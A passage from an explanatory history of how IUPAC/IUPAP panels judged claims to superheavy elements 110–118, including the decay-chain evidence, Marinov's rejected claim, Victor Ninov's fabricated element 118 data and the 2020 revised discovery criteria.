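GSI's case for element 112 was weaker. GSI had fired zinc-70 at lead-208 and reported two chains that began with copernicium-277. One reached nobelium-257 and matched it very well. But one step earlier in that chain, the alpha particle that GSI assigned to rutherfordium-261 had 0.24 MeV too much energy, and the detector was accurate to about 0.02 MeV. The other chain stopped after seaborgium-265, which had taken more than three times its known half-life to decay.

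By 2003 GSI had withdrawn the shorter chain, which was missing from the original data, and had found a new one. GSI still had only two chains, and the panel did not yet accept the claim because neither chain was complete enough to establish it alone.

Meanwhile, in 1999, a team at Dubna led by Yuri Oganessian had reported making element 112 by hot fusion. It described two nuclei of copernicium-283, made from calcium-48 and uranium-238. Both had undergone spontaneous fission, with an estimated half-life of 81 seconds. The team observed no alpha decay and no known descendant, so the choice of beam and target was almost the only evidence that the nuclei were element 112.

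Two attempts to detect Dubna's isotope failed. Loveland, Gregorich and colleagues described a run of about five and a half days at Berkeley in *Search for the Production of Element 112*. They first checked their separator on nobelium-252, which they made by a well-understood reaction and detected by its fission. They then fired calcium at uranium and recorded no event that looked like element 112. At a cross-section of 1.6 picobarns, they would have expected to see one fission.

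Dubna had reported 5 picobarns. At that value, Berkeley should have seen about three nuclei and had only about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none. But Dubna's figure came from just two events, and its margin of error extended down to 1.8 picobarns. At that lower value, Berkeley had about a one-in-three chance of seeing none. The Berkeley result was a reason to doubt Dubna's data but did not disprove them, and the JWP later said the run had not been sensitive enough to do so.

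The other attempt used chemistry. In *First attempt to chemically identify element 112*, Yakushev, Buklanov and colleagues assumed that element 112 would behave like mercury, because it lies below mercury in the periodic table. They added neodymium to their uranium target so that the same beam would also make mercury, and tried to collect both elements. They found no fission from element 112. Loveland and colleagues pointed out that this would set a limit similar to Berkeley's if the assumption was right, but that element 112 might instead behave like the gas radon. The panel described both attempts as independent, although this one took place at Dubna and Oganessian was a co-author.

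These experiments tested only Dubna's reaction and had no direct bearing on GSI's claim, but they helped justify the panel's caution about Dubna's claim. Dubna later fired calcium at uranium for 29 days, at the energy Berkeley had used, and found nothing. A further 15 days at a slightly higher energy produced two fissions. In a later series of experiments with several targets, copernicium-283 appeared to emit an alpha particle of about 9.5 MeV with a half-life of around four seconds. Its daughter, darmstadtium-279, then fissioned in a fraction of a second. If the panel had accepted the 1999 claim, it would have endorsed a description of copernicium-283 that Dubna's later work contradicted.

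### What persuaded the panel in 2009

The next working party finally credited GSI with element 112. Barber, Gäggeler and colleagues (2009), in *Discovery of the element with atomic number 112*, gave most weight to an experiment at RIKEN, a research institute in Japan. A team under Kosuke Morita had repeated the zinc-and-lead reaction and found two more chains of copernicium-277. Both chains passed through hassium-269, whose alpha energy matched GSI's measurement, and ended when rutherfordium-261 underwent fission, as in GSI's second chain. With so few events, an unrelated alpha particle can always be mistaken for a member of the chain, so the panel found it especially reassuring that RIKEN's detector had recorded extremely little background.

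The TWG preferred confirmation by another laboratory using another technique. RIKEN was another laboratory, but it had used the same reaction as GSI. Researchers studying hassium provided the other technique. They made hassium-269 directly from magnesium and curium and separated it chemically as a volatile oxide. It had an alpha energy of 9.1 MeV and an average lifetime of about 22 seconds, close to the 9.2 MeV and 21 seconds in GSI's chains. The decays that followed led to known nuclei.

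A new analysis also explained the rutherfordium decay, which had been the worst mismatch in the chain. It covered 60 decays from seaborgium-265 to rutherfordium-261, which other physicists had produced from neon and curium, and supported the existence of an isomer of rutherfordium-261 that lives for about three seconds and emits an alpha particle of 8.51 MeV. That was a good match for the 8.52 MeV GSI had reported in 1996.

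Kragh credits teams at Dubna with confirming element 112. The panel instead credited Morita's group at RIKEN and the hassium work, and GSI's *The Discovery of Element 112* also credits RIKEN.

By this time so many laboratories worked together that neutral experts were hard to find. One panel member, the Swiss chemist Heinz Gäggeler, had worked on some of the hassium experiments on which the ruling relied. According to IUPAP's *Report of Inter-Union Group I.U.19*, he stayed out of discussions of work he had taken part in, and later left the panel to avoid any suggestion of impropriety. The panel sent its draft to the laboratories so that they could correct factual errors.

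### Marinov's claim to element 112

Amnon Marinov, an Israeli physicist, had claimed element 112 in 1971, 25 years before GSI did. He and his British colleagues studied tungsten that physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had bombarded with high-energy protons. They proposed that a proton sometimes broke up a tungsten nucleus, and that one of the fragments then fused with another tungsten nucleus. A strontium fragment (38 protons) and a tungsten nucleus (74 protons) would make element 112.

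The team extracted the mercury from two tungsten targets, expecting element 112 to come with it, and recorded about a hundred fissions. The activity had a half-life of several weeks. They later put some of the material through a mass separator and found fissions at masses between 272 and 318. They interpreted the lowest of these as element 112 itself and most of the others as molecules containing it.

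The TWG had thought the data behind Marinov's claim insufficient but hoped for further work. The JWP rejected the claim in 2001, 2003 and 2009. It objected that fission is weak evidence of which nucleus has split, and that the team had not run blank samples or ordinary mercury to check whether the supposed molecules would form. The claim also required fusion to be several orders of magnitude more likely than anyone had observed, and isomers to live far longer than theory allowed. Other groups that bombarded heavy targets with protons had found no products more than about six places above the target in atomic number, while Marinov's claim required a product 38 places above it.

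In *Response to "Discovery of the element with atomic number 112"*, Marinov, Kolb and Weil (2009) pointed out that the TWG had listed mass measurement and chemistry as excellent criteria, and that they had used both. They also argued that nobody had properly repeated their experiment. Some of the groups that found nothing had used uranium instead of tungsten, and in their tests the expected signal was 150 times weaker than the detector's background.

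Barber and colleagues had anticipated the demand for an exact repetition, writing that "cloning of methodology" could easily hide a systematic error and that the criteria called for independent evidence. Marinov and colleagues replied that, by this reasoning, GSI's second chain was a clone of its first and RIKEN's experiment was a clone of GSI's.

This is a fair criticism of the panel's wording. RIKEN did copy GSI's reaction, and the panel treated the result as important support. But RIKEN used its own apparatus, the chains ended in a known nucleus, and the hassium experiments had reached the middle of the same chain by another route. Marinov's claim had no comparable support. His objection to the negative experiments is stronger, since a search that could not have detected the signal is poor evidence against it. But the panel needed positive evidence beyond reasonable doubt, which he had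 not supplied, so it did not have to show that he was wrong.

His team's later claims to have found long-lived isomers in natural thorium were not confirmed either. Two groups looked for the isomers with a different kind of mass spectrometry and found none. One group set a limit about 2,000 times below Marinov's lowest estimate, although he disputed its measurements.

### Elements 114 and 116: a new known descendant

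Dubna, working with the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had claimed element 114 in 1999 and element 116 soon afterwards. In 2003 Karol and colleagues called the work careful and of high quality but declined to accept it. The decay chains agreed well with one another, but they passed only through nuclei that nobody had identified and ended in fission. The team also had not measured X-rays that would have revealed an atomic number. Dubna later revised some of the isotopes, raising the mass numbers in several chains by one. The atomic numbers stayed the same, so a ruling in Dubna's favour in 2003 would have credited the right elements even though some of the isotopes had been misidentified.

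The solution came from copernicium-283, the isotope that had caused the confusion. Calcium, which has 20 protons, fuses with uranium (92) to make element 112 directly. It fuses with plutonium (94) to make element 114, which becomes element 112 after one alpha decay, and with curium (96) to make element 116, which becomes element 112 after two. This is a cross-bombardment, in which physicists use different combinations of beam and target to reach the same nucleus. If the assignments were right, the same copernicium-283 should appear with all three targets. At Dubna it did, with an alpha energy of about 9.5 MeV and a lifetime of a few seconds.

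GSI then tried the uranium reaction too and reported four nuclei of copernicium-283. Two emitted alpha particles of 9.52 MeV and two underwent fission. In 2009 the panel called Dubna's identification of the isotope very likely. Barber, Karol and colleagues (2011), in *Discovery of the elements with atomic numbers greater than or equal to 113*, accepted it with confidence. They noted in a footnote that Berkeley, whose earlier search had found nothing, had now also confirmed the isotope. Because copernicium-283 was now a known descendant, the panel could use it to identify the heavier nuclei that decayed into it.

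Sixteen of Dubna's events, from plutonium and curium targets, passed through element 114 to copernicium-283. The panel credited the Dubna–Livermore collaboration with element 114. There were only three such events for element 116, two published in 2004 and one in 2006, all from the same laboratory. The GSI experiment on which the panel relied had made copernicium-283, into which both elements decay, but had not made element 114 or 116.

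Barber and colleagues defended this approach, arguing that cross-bombardments, even in a single laboratory, could sometimes provide the corroboration that panels had previously sought from independent experiments. This is reasonable up to a point, because a different target changes the reaction and its by-products, and a coincidence in one experiment is unlikely to recur in the others. But a cross-bombardment uses the same detectors, and the team analyses the data in the same way. This made GSI's experiment important, since it checked the one nucleus on which all the other identifications depended.

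The argument also depends on no protons escaping when the nuclei fuse. If each reaction lost one proton, every assigned atomic number would be one too high, and the results from the three targets would still agree. The panel discounted this possibility because the merged nucleus has a temperature equivalent to about 1 MeV or less, while a proton would have to overcome a barrier at least ten times as high. It added that it would welcome more experimental evidence.

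The panel's argument was weaker when it wrote that it had already accepted element 111 on two chains, because it had accepted that element on six, three of which passed through known descendants. GSI's claim to element 112 would have been a closer precedent, although RIKEN had contributed two more chains to the evidence. The mistake does not seem to have undermined the ruling on element 116. *Rare Isotope Formation in Complete Fusion and Multinucleon Transfer Reactions in Collisions* (2022) lists GSI and RIKEN alongside Dubna as laboratories that have studied the production of element 116 from calcium and curium.

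### From claim to recognition

Each of the five elements gained recognition six to thirteen years after the successful team first claimed it in a paper.

| Element | First claim | Recognised | Years | Evidence that satisfied the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, darmstadtium | 1995 | 2001 | 6 | Four chains at GSI, reaching known descendants |
| 111, roentgenium | 1995 | 2003 | 8 | Six chains at GSI, three of them through known descendants |
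| 112, copernicium | 1996 | 2009 | 13 | Two chains at GSI and two at RIKEN; separate work on hassium |
| 114, flerovium | 1999 | 2011 | 12 | Sixteen events at Dubna through copernicium-283, which GSI had confirmed |
| 116, livermorium | 2001 | 2011 | 10 | Three chains at Dubna through copernicium-283 |

Some of this time passed after the evidence had been gathered. GSI published the decisive chains for element 110 in 1995, and the panel required no confirmation from another laboratory, but the unions did not ask for submissions until 1998 and the panel did not report until 2001. Most of the wait for element 112 was for confirmation, since RIKEN did not publish its chains in a journal until 2007. The panel extended its deadline to June of that year because important new results were arriving, then published its ruling in May 2009. It stopped accepting papers on elements 114 and 116 in July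 2008 and published its ruling in June 2011.

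## The false claim to element 118

Two years before Dubna published its first claim to element 116, a team at Berkeley announced that it had made both that element and element 118. Other laboratories tried the same reaction and found nothing, but they could not prove the claim wrong. The proof came from a search of Berkeley's own data files. Before publication, only Victor Ninov, the physicist who reported the events, had traced them back to those files.

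### A theory and three decay chains

In the late 1990s element 118 seemed out of reach, because cold-fusion cross-sections had fallen so steeply up to element 112 that, by the usual extrapolation, no existing accelerator could make it at a useful rate. But Robert Smolańczuk, a Polish theorist visiting Berkeley, calculated a cross-section of 670 picobarns for krypton-86 (36 protons) striking lead-208 (82 protons), two unusually stable nuclei. According to Physics Today's *Lawrence Berkeley Lab Concludes that Evidence of Element 118 Was a Fabrication* (2002), this was perhaps 100,000 times what physicists would otherwise have expected.

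The Berkeley team tested the prediction with a newly installed separator, running it for about ten days in April and May 1999. *Observation of Superheavy Nuclei Produced in the Reaction of 86Kr with 208Pb* (Ninov, Gregorich and colleagues, 1999) reported three decay chains, in each of which a heavy nucleus landed in the detector and then decayed by six alpha emissions from element 118 to seaborgium, element 106. The team had recorded 17 of the 18 alpha particles and suggested that the missing one was emitted within 120 microseconds of the nucleus's arrival, while the electronics were still busy.

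The three chains implied a cross-section of 2.2 picobarns, about 300 times less than Smolańczuk had predicted but about 300 times more than the usual extrapolation. Physicists who knew only the extrapolation would have had good reason to distrust such a yield, but it looked modest compared with his prediction.

The team also needed the theory to identify the element, because all seven isotopes in the chain were new, leaving no known descendant to count back from. The case for atomic number 118 depended on the choice of beam and target, and on how well the decay energies and lifetimes matched Smolańczuk's predictions. Kenneth Gregorich, the team leader, nevertheless said that the chains "unambiguously signalled" element 118, according to Physics World's *Element 118 disappears two years after it was discovered* (2001). Ninov later wrote that he had insisted on more cautious wording in the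 paper, because the team had not measured the atomic number directly.

### Why the failed searches were not enough

GSI tried the reaction that summer with 2.9 × 10¹⁸ krypton ions, more than the 2.3 × 10¹⁸ that Berkeley had reported, and found no chains. RIKEN found none with 2 × 10¹⁸ ions. *Element 118 Bows Out* (Physics Today, 2001) reported that a search at the GANIL accelerator in Caen, France, also failed. Berkeley ran the reaction again in the spring of 2000 with about 3 × 10¹⁸ ions and found no chains.

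If GSI and RIKEN could detect as large a share of the new nuclei as Berkeley, then at Berkeley's published rate GSI should have seen nearly four chains, with about a 2% chance of seeing none. RIKEN should have seen two or three, with about a 7% chance of seeing none. The probability of both labs seeing none would have been below 0.2%.

That is strong evidence against the claim only if the two laboratories had no common reason to miss the element. Both had copied Berkeley's reaction and tried to match its beam energy, and these reactions work only within a limited range of energies. Berkeley's cyclotron staff thought they knew the beam's absolute energy to within 0.8%, or nearly 4 MeV. If Berkeley had misjudged its beam energy, everyone else would have aimed at the wrong value. A calibration in July 1999 agreed with GSI's data to within 2 MeV, so a large error was unlikely, but nobody knew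 how narrow the range of workable energies was.

Berkeley's own failure also had a possible innocent explanation. In January 2001 four colleagues from outside the team, led by I-Yang Lee, reported that a new filter in the circuit of one of the separator's magnets had weakened its field by 3%. One calibration suggested that the magnet needed 4.5% more current to re-centre the reaction products on the detector. If the same was true for element 118, only about a quarter of the nuclei would have hit the detector. The team should then have expected less than one chain instead of three in its 2000 experiment, and had nearly an even chance of seeing none. Lee's group thought the magnet setting was the most likely reason for the discrepancy, although they could not explain the calibration.

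The group also considered whether the 1999 chains could be false. It noted that the probability of random background producing three such chains was less than one in 10¹⁹. It looked for electronic noise, an unexpected isotope in the beam and software errors. It did not list fabrication as a possibility, and a calculation about random background could not have detected it.

K. H. Schmidt, a physicist at GSI, had already found a problem in 2000 by analyzing the published decay times, which required no beam time. Radioactive decay is random, so a set of decay times should include some much shorter than average and some much longer. The times for element 118 were suspiciously alike, and Schmidt showed that real decays would produce such a pattern less than 5% of the time. Lee's group replied that the times looked normal when each step of the chain was examined separately, but that left only three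 times per step, too few for a strong test. Gregorich later ran a fuller test on 27 decay times, including those from a fourth, unpublished chain. Of a million simulated sets, fewer than 1% were more tightly clustered than Ninov's.

The failed searches were only statistical evidence against the claim. The committee that later investigated Ninov for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory acknowledged that the searches alone did not "conclusively rule out" real events in 1999.

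### The search of the raw data

Lee's group had recommended, above all, finishing an independent analysis of the old and new data. An attempt to read the 1999 tapes with a new program had failed because the programmers did not fully understand the tape format. The team had still not done the analysis when it began another run in April 2001.

During that run Ninov reported a new chain. In 1999 he had been the only member of the team working directly from the raw data, but by then several colleagues could also analyse the files. One of them, Walter Loveland, tried to reproduce the chain and could not. In June a working group led by Darleane Hoffman, a senior member of the team, re-examined the 1999 files. Tom Ginter searched all of them with his own program, and Larry Phair searched the most relevant ones with another. Ninov also searched the files, using a method similar to his original one.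 None of the three found any of the published chains.

A search of a data file may also find nothing because the program is faulty, so the group tested all three programs on a chain of element 110 that the team had recorded in October 2000. Each program found it. The whole exercise took about a week.

Ninov agreed that the 1999 files, as he and his colleagues analysed them in 2001, did not contain the chains. The remaining dispute was over how the chains had got into the paper.

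Without the failed searches, the team might never have had a reason to check its data files. But a search for new atoms depends on the beam energy, the target, the magnets and luck, any of which could explain a failure to find them. Checking the files avoided these uncertainties because the team only had to see whether the reported events were on the tapes. This check could expose only a mismatch between the paper and the data, however, so it would not have caught Berkeley's mistake over element 102 in 1958, when the team misread a real signal.

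### Retraction and investigation

The laboratory withdrew the claim on 27 July 2001. Its director, Charles Shank, commented in Berkeley Lab's *Results of Element 118 Experiment Retracted* (2001) that "science is self-correcting". In October the journal, *Physical Review Letters*, declined to print the retraction because Ninov refused to sign it. The other fourteen authors released their own statement in January 2002. Gregorich, Loveland and colleagues wrote in *Non-Observation of the Production of Superheavy Nuclei in the Reaction of 86Kr* that the chains "are not in the original data files". The journal finally published the retraction in July 2002 as an editorial note, explaining that all but one of the authors had asked for it.

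Meanwhile, a technical committee under Gerald Lynch, a particle physicist at the laboratory, had been investigating where the chains came from. The best evidence concerned the 2001 chain, because the analysis program kept a log. An entry made at 12:54 on 7 May listed a heavy nucleus in strip 12 of the detector, followed by three alpha particles at the same spot. When someone ran the program on the same data at 15:03, the output listed the nucleus in strip 2, and two of the alpha particles were missing. Each line of the log also gave a running total of the intervals since the start of the file. The times inside the chain differed between the two versions, but those before and after it matched exactly. A software fault would have changed every later time as well. Lynch's committee concluded that somebody had edited the output and pasted it into the log.

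For one of the published chains, the committee found recovery files that a text editor had saved in May 1999. The earlier file had three events whose times and positions matched the tape but whose energies had been altered. In the next day's version, somebody had added the heavy nucleus and another event and changed some of the clock readings. Five days later, Ninov sent Loveland a nearly identical list as evidence for the chain.

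The laboratory then appointed a formal committee of four physicists. Three were its own, and the chairman, Rochus Vogt, was from the California Institute of Technology. In March 2002 the committee reported "clear and convincing evidence" that Ninov had fabricated data. It reasoned that he was the only team member in 1999 who knew how to use the analysis program, that he had announced all the chains, and that he would almost certainly have noticed if someone else had invented them. The laboratory dismissed him in May.

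Ninov denied everything and started a grievance proceeding. He said that his password was widely known and that anyone could have changed the files in his account. He also suggested that someone had removed genuine chains from the tapes. He first suggested that it was people who resented how much beam time the team received, and later that it was teammates who had become nervous when other laboratories found nothing.

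Part of this defence was sound. The committee confirmed that other people could get into Ninov's files, and the laboratory had not restricted access to the tapes until mid-2001. Two tapes from the 2001 run were missing, including the one that should have held the new chain, although a copy of that tape survived on disk. But an old log was strong evidence against the theory that someone had removed the events. It recorded a 15 April 1999 analysis of two files in which Ninov said he had found chains, and it listed neither chain. The team had recorded those files on 11 April, so a saboteur would have had to find and erase the chains within four days, while Ninov was working on the same data and long before any other laboratory had reported failing to reproduce the result.

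The log also shows that the team could have discovered the problem almost six weeks before it submitted the paper. The committee found it "incredible" that not one collaborator had traced the chains back to the tapes, and said that doing so took no special expertise. For two of the published chains, the team had relied on Ninov's handwritten notes. Albert Ghiorso, who had been discovering elements for half a century, told Physics Today that with complicated equipment "you tend to trust the group's best guy to do it right". Ninov said he was surprised that nobody had checked, because he had expected Loveland and Gregorich to review the data themselves.

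Pier Oddone, the laboratory's deputy director, thought the main reason for independent checking within a team was to catch honest errors, which are far more common than fraud. This seems right, and it makes the omission harder to excuse, because the team could have asked a second person to read the tape without suspecting Ninov.

### Two missing chains in Germany

Ninov had worked at GSI before he moved to Berkeley, and had led the data analysis for its experiments on elements 110, 111 and 112. In 2001 Sigurd Hofmann's team used the original tapes to check all 34 decay chains of these elements that it had measured since 1994. It reproduced 32 exactly. The other two, one of element 110 and one of element 112, were in the text files the team had used for its papers but not in the raw data.

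For element 110, the text file had a nucleus followed by three alpha decays, but the tape had only one. For element 112, the tape had an alpha particle of the published energy, but it came 11 seconds after the nucleus, not 400 microseconds. That delay fitted polonium-212, a by-product of other reactions. GSI used the same analysis program as Berkeley, and the team ruled out a software error because the program had processed all the neighbouring events correctly.

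Hofmann's team did not name Ninov in its paper and wrote that it could not exclude human error. By the following year Hofmann had ruled out a simple mistake, and he told Physics Today that mistrusting a close collaborator and friend had been "unthinkable". Ninov replied that once people label someone a fabricator, they go after his past too.

The discoveries survived because neither depended on the missing chain. Element 110 still had its other three chains. A new run in May 2000 had produced a chain for element 112 that agreed with the remaining 1996 chain down to seaborgium-265.

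The unions' panel could not have noticed the spurious chain when it recognised element 110, because it worked from published papers. The redundant evidence it had demanded protected its decision from the error.

The 2003 panel never had to reject Berkeley's claim to element 118. Its report (Karol and colleagues, 2003) included the element in the title, but Berkeley had withdrawn the claim two years earlier. A later panel credited a different team in Karol, Barber and colleagues (2016), *Discovery of the element with atomic number Z = 118*. The 2003 panel would probably have rejected Berkeley's claim anyway, as it rejected Dubna's claim to element 114, because the decay chains reached no known descendant. But applying its criteria would not have revealed that Berkeley's data were invented.

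## Elements 113, 115, 117 and 118 and the revised rules

On 30 December 2015 IUPAC announced the discovery of the four elements still missing from the seventh row of the periodic table. According to IUPAC's *Discovery and Assignment of Elements with Atomic Numbers 113, 115, 117 and 118*, the fourth JWP had credited element 113 to RIKEN in Japan, elements 115 and 117 to Dubna, Livermore and Oak Ridge, and element 118 to Dubna and Livermore. The names nihonium, moscovium, tennessine and oganesson became official eleven months later, as reported in EuChemS's *Names for New Elements 113, 115, 117 and 118 Now Approved* (2016).

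The panel consisted of Paul Karol, a nuclear chemist, and four physicists. The laboratories had until May 2012 to submit papers. The previous panel had rejected the claims to elements 113, 115 and 118 in 2011, so the outcome depended largely on the evidence the laboratories had added.

### Element 113

In February 2004 the Dubna–Livermore team published four decay chains that it had obtained by firing calcium-48 at americium-243. The reaction made element 115, which turned into element 113 after one alpha decay. In October Kosuke Morita's team at RIKEN published a single chain that began with element 113 itself. It had fired zinc-70 at bismuth-209, whose protons (30 and 83) add up to 113, and it published a second chain in 2007. RIKEN identified the nuclei in its chains as follows:

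nihonium-278 (113) → roentgenium-274 (111) → meitnerium-270 (109) → bohrium-266 (107) → dubnium-262 (105)

In both chains the dubnium nucleus then underwent fission. The 2011 panel found this work very promising but wanted more events and a firmer link to known nuclei. It was also troubled by differences between the two chains. Bohrium-266 emitted an alpha particle of 9.08 MeV in the first and 9.77 MeV in the second, and dubnium-262 lasted 41 seconds in the first and 0.8 seconds in the second.

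RIKEN supplied the missing link by making bohrium-266 directly from sodium and curium. It recorded 16 convincing chains, four of which continued through dubnium-262 to the alpha decay of lawrencium-258, a known nucleus. A group at Lanzhou in China had made the same bohrium isotope from magnesium and americium in 2006, and its measurements agreed. In 2012, RIKEN reported a third chain of nihonium-278. This time dubnium-262 emitted an alpha particle instead of undergoing fission, and lawrencium-258 emitted another. Both energies matched values tabulated in 2001. Five alpha decays, each removing two protons, had led to lawrencium, which is element 103, so the chain had begun with element 113.

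The panel still had to explain why the first two chains looked so different. When a nucleus with an odd number of protons emits an alpha particle, it often leaves its daughter in an excited state, and the alpha particle has correspondingly less energy. If the next alpha particle carries off the difference, the sum of the two energies stays the same. The panel found that the sum of the first two alpha energies was nearly the same in all three chains, and that the sum of the first four was nearly the same in the first and third.

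But an excited nucleus can also lose its extra energy as a gamma ray that the detector misses. The panel admitted this weakness, and the 2017 Joint Working Group (JWG), which the unions set up to revise the criteria, rejected the method for nuclei of this kind. Hofmann, Dmitriev and colleagues wrote in *On the discovery of new elements (IUPAC/IUPAP Report)* (2020) that such sums have "no significance" unless physicists know the complete decay path. The dubnium-262 in the second chain also decayed oddly fast, within 0.8 seconds. If its mean lifetime is 37.5 seconds, as the Lanzhou group measured, that happens only about 2% of the time. The ruling does not depend on the second chain, however, because the third reaches two known descendants and two laboratories had made bohrium-266 by other routes.

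Dubna had far more events. By 2013 it had recorded another 24 chains of its main isotope, and a team at GSI had recorded 22 more from the same reaction. These were too many to be a fluke. But all the chains came from the same beam and target, passed only through new nuclei, and ended in the fission of dubnium-268 about a day later. If Dubna had misjudged the atomic number of the first nucleus, the same error would have applied to every further chain.

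The Dubna–Livermore team had tried to settle the matter chemically by collecting the long-lived dubnium and showing that it behaved like niobium and tantalum, the elements above it in the periodic table. Two experiments found 15 and 5 fissions in the expected chemical fractions. The panel replied that theory could not yet predict the chemistry of such heavy elements well enough to tell element 105 from element 104. It also doubted the purity of the samples, in which a group at Livermore had later found americium, curium and polonium. The TWG had given Dubna half the credit for element 104 because of a chemical experiment, but that experiment only had to distinguish a volatile chloride from much less volatile ones.

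Dubna later made two heavier isotopes of element 113, one of them by two routes, but the panel ruled that these could not confirm the different isotopes reported in Dubna's 2004 and 2007 papers. The panel therefore credited RIKEN with the discovery, although RIKEN had observed three decay chains and Dubna about fifty.

Dubna may nevertheless have made the element first. Hofmann's group tentatively suggested that a chain recorded there in late 1998 and published as element 114 had included a nucleus of element 113. The group agreed that this deserved no credit, because nobody could have identified the nucleus at the time. The case of the 2004 paper is less clear. Under the JWG's rules, a first result that was not completely convincing keeps its priority if later experiments largely confirm it. If later work confirms Dubna's atomic numbers, that rule would seem to favour Dubna, although the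 JWG credited RIKEN.

### Elements 115 and 117

The panel accepted elements 115 and 117 because each supported the other. Dubna had fired calcium-48 at berkelium, which has 97 protons, and assigned the products to this chain:

tennessine-293 (117) → moscovium-289 (115) → nihonium-285 (113) → roentgenium-281 (111) → fission

When the team fired calcium-48 at americium, which has 95 protons, four of the decay chains appeared to begin with moscovium-289. Their energies and lifetimes agreed well with the later steps of six chains from berkelium. The panel treated this agreement as proof of elements 115 and 117, much as an earlier panel had used copernicium-283 to establish elements 114 and 116. But GSI had made copernicium-283 itself before the earlier panel relied on it. GSI's americium experiment had produced two lighter isotopes of element 115 but no moscovium-289, so the evidence for the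 nucleus that linked elements 115 and 117 came only from Dubna.

Claes Fahlander and colleagues at Lund University in Sweden concluded that a link between the two sets of chains was highly unlikely, according to Scientific American's *The Battle behind the Periodic Table's Latest Additions*. Alpha energies from odd-numbered elements can vary by several hundred kiloelectronvolts even when the nuclei are identical, so similar averages from a handful of decays are weak evidence of a match. The panel heard of the group's concern in February 2015, ten months before the announcement. Fahlander expected later experiments to support both elements, but called the decision "premature".

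Robert Barber, a panel member, answered that the panel had been "very concerned" about this kind of evidence but had concluded that there was no alternative. That explains why they used it but not why they could not wait, when earlier panels had made Dubna wait for element 114 in much the same circumstances. Vladimir Utyonkov, a Dubna physicist, rejected the Lund argument and thought the claim was robust. Walter Loveland of Oregon State University also supported the overall decision.

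The panel also argued that the wide spread of alpha energies was typical of odd-numbered elements, which made it unlikely that a proton had escaped during fusion and left an even-numbered element. This check is useful, but it would not reveal the loss of an alpha particle, which removes two protons and leaves another odd-numbered element.

X-rays would have given a more direct answer. The GSI team, which included Fahlander, had looked for them in the decays of element 115 and its descendants, but recorded too few at the predicted energies to persuade the panel. Later work at RIKEN, which the JWG cited in 2020, supported the identification of livermorium-292, copernicium-283 and their descendants. This strengthened the case for the even-numbered elements but did not test the disputed link. The JWG, of which Fahlander was a member, nevertheless concluded that the combined evidence identified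 elements 115 and 117 unambiguously.

### Element 118

Dubna and Livermore made element 118 by firing calcium-48 at californium. In 2006 they published three decay chains that began with oganesson-294 and passed through livermorium-290 to flerovium-286. The chains agreed closely, and the first alpha particle in each had an energy of about 11.7 MeV. The 2011 panel praised the agreement but did not accept the claim because none of the chains reached a known nucleus.

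A fourth chain turned up in 2012, during an experiment on element 117. By then, as much as 28% of the berkelium-249 target had decayed into californium-249, from which the beam could make element 118. One nucleus of oganesson-294 appeared, with an alpha energy of 11.68 MeV.

The panel gave equal weight to evidence about the isotopes lower in the decay chain. Dubna had made livermorium-290 directly from curium and flerovium-286 from plutonium. Two experiments at Berkeley had also made flerovium-286 from plutonium, each producing one decay chain. Karol and colleagues accepted that these experiments linked element 118 to known isotopes and credited the discovery to the 2006 paper.

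This was a mixture of repetition and confirmation. The additional chain of oganesson-294 came from the claimants, while the Berkeley experiments independently confirmed a nucleus two alpha decays further down the chain. Much of Dubna's supporting work had been published by 2006. The Berkeley chains, the fourth oganesson chain and the recognition of elements 114 and 116 in 2011 changed the outcome.

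### Complaints about the procedure

In May 2016, shortly before the names were due, about fifty researchers met at Bäckaskog Castle in Sweden. Loveland told Scientific American that most of them voted to delay the announcement of the names and that some of the Russian scientists walked out. David Hinde, an Australian physicist, asked whether the panel's findings were "scientifically satisfactory", and very few people said yes. The unions announced the proposed names in June anyway. Bruce McKellar, then president of IUPAP, had doubts, but most of the experts he consulted thought the panel's conclusions were probably sound even if some of its analysis was not.

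Utyonkov, whose laboratory had been credited with discovering three of the four elements, complained that the panel lacked leading experts in making heavy elements and that its drafts contained many errors. Karol replied that the members had tried to follow the published criteria and were "extremely comfortable" with their report.

Cecilia Jarlskog, a Lund physicist and former president of IUPAP, went further in *Validation of new superheavy elements and IUPAC-IUPAP joint working group* (2016), calling the unions' collaboration a failure and arguing that physicists should judge new elements because chemists lack the competence. Berkeley had complained in 1993 that the TWG had too many physicists. Jarlskog's charge does not fit the 2015 panel, four-fifths of whom were physicists. It has more force against the way IUPAC managed the process, since Karol acknowledged that he had dealt almost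 exclusively with the chemists' union.

IUPAC made its announcement before its executive committee had approved the findings, a step its rules required, and before IUPAP had seen them. Jan Reedijk, who headed IUPAC's inorganic chemistry division, said that the union wanted to prevent leaks and that the laboratories were eager for the news to come out. He noted that referees had done their work and gave his approval "in less than an hour". IUPAC's journal had received the element 118 report on 14 December and accepted it on 29 December, one day before the announcement.

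It is less clear who the scientific referees were. Lynn Soby, IUPAC's executive director, said that the drafts went to several laboratories, mainly those involved in the discoveries, and to another reviewer suggested by a laboratory. A committee on terminology then checked wording and format. Soby thought it appropriate for the laboratories to scrutinize the science because they had the expertise. Utyonkov had assumed that he and two colleagues were only checking facts and figures while 15 independent experts did the real review. "I don't know how we can be considered as independent referees," he said. IUPAC later said that independent experts had also refereed the reports.

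According to Soby, the winning claimants had done most of the scientific review of the decision in their favour. Claimants are good at spotting wrong numbers in a draft, but they have little reason to challenge a ruling that credits them.

### What the JWG changed

The JWG had six members. Sigurd Hofmann of GSI chaired it, and the others came from Dubna, Berkeley, Oak Ridge, RIKEN and Lund. The unions allowed people from claimant laboratories to serve because the group would not judge any claims. The group delivered a provisional report in May 2018, and the unions published the final version in August 2020, after a public comment period.

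The rules on confirmation did not change between the two versions. One of the few edits concerned the rivalry between chemists and physicists. In 2018 Hofmann and colleagues wrote that physical methods alone had identified the elements discovered since 1981. The final text keeps this point but first acknowledges that both professions have been discovering elements for more than a century.

Under what the JWG called a "one event rule", a single decay chain can establish a new element without confirmation. The chain must lead to a nucleus that other experiments have already securely identified, and an examination of the experiment and its analysis must leave no doubt that the result is correct. This relaxes the 1991 waiver, which also required that repeating the experiment would be an unreasonable burden. The JWG reprinted the 1991 passage in full but left the words about burden out of the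 key statements it picked out, so a laboratory with one excellent chain would apparently no longer have to show that a repeat would be too burdensome. The panel that accepted element 110 in 2001 had not argued that a repeat would be too burdensome either.

The JWG reasoned that laboratories had used the same kinds of reaction, separator and detector for every element since 107, so each success had also helped to verify the method. It regarded this track record as a partial substitute for repeating a particular experiment. That is a sensible guard against unknown faults in the technique, but it offers less protection against faults in one team's data, since the chains invented at Berkeley supposedly came from familiar types of fusion reaction and separator.

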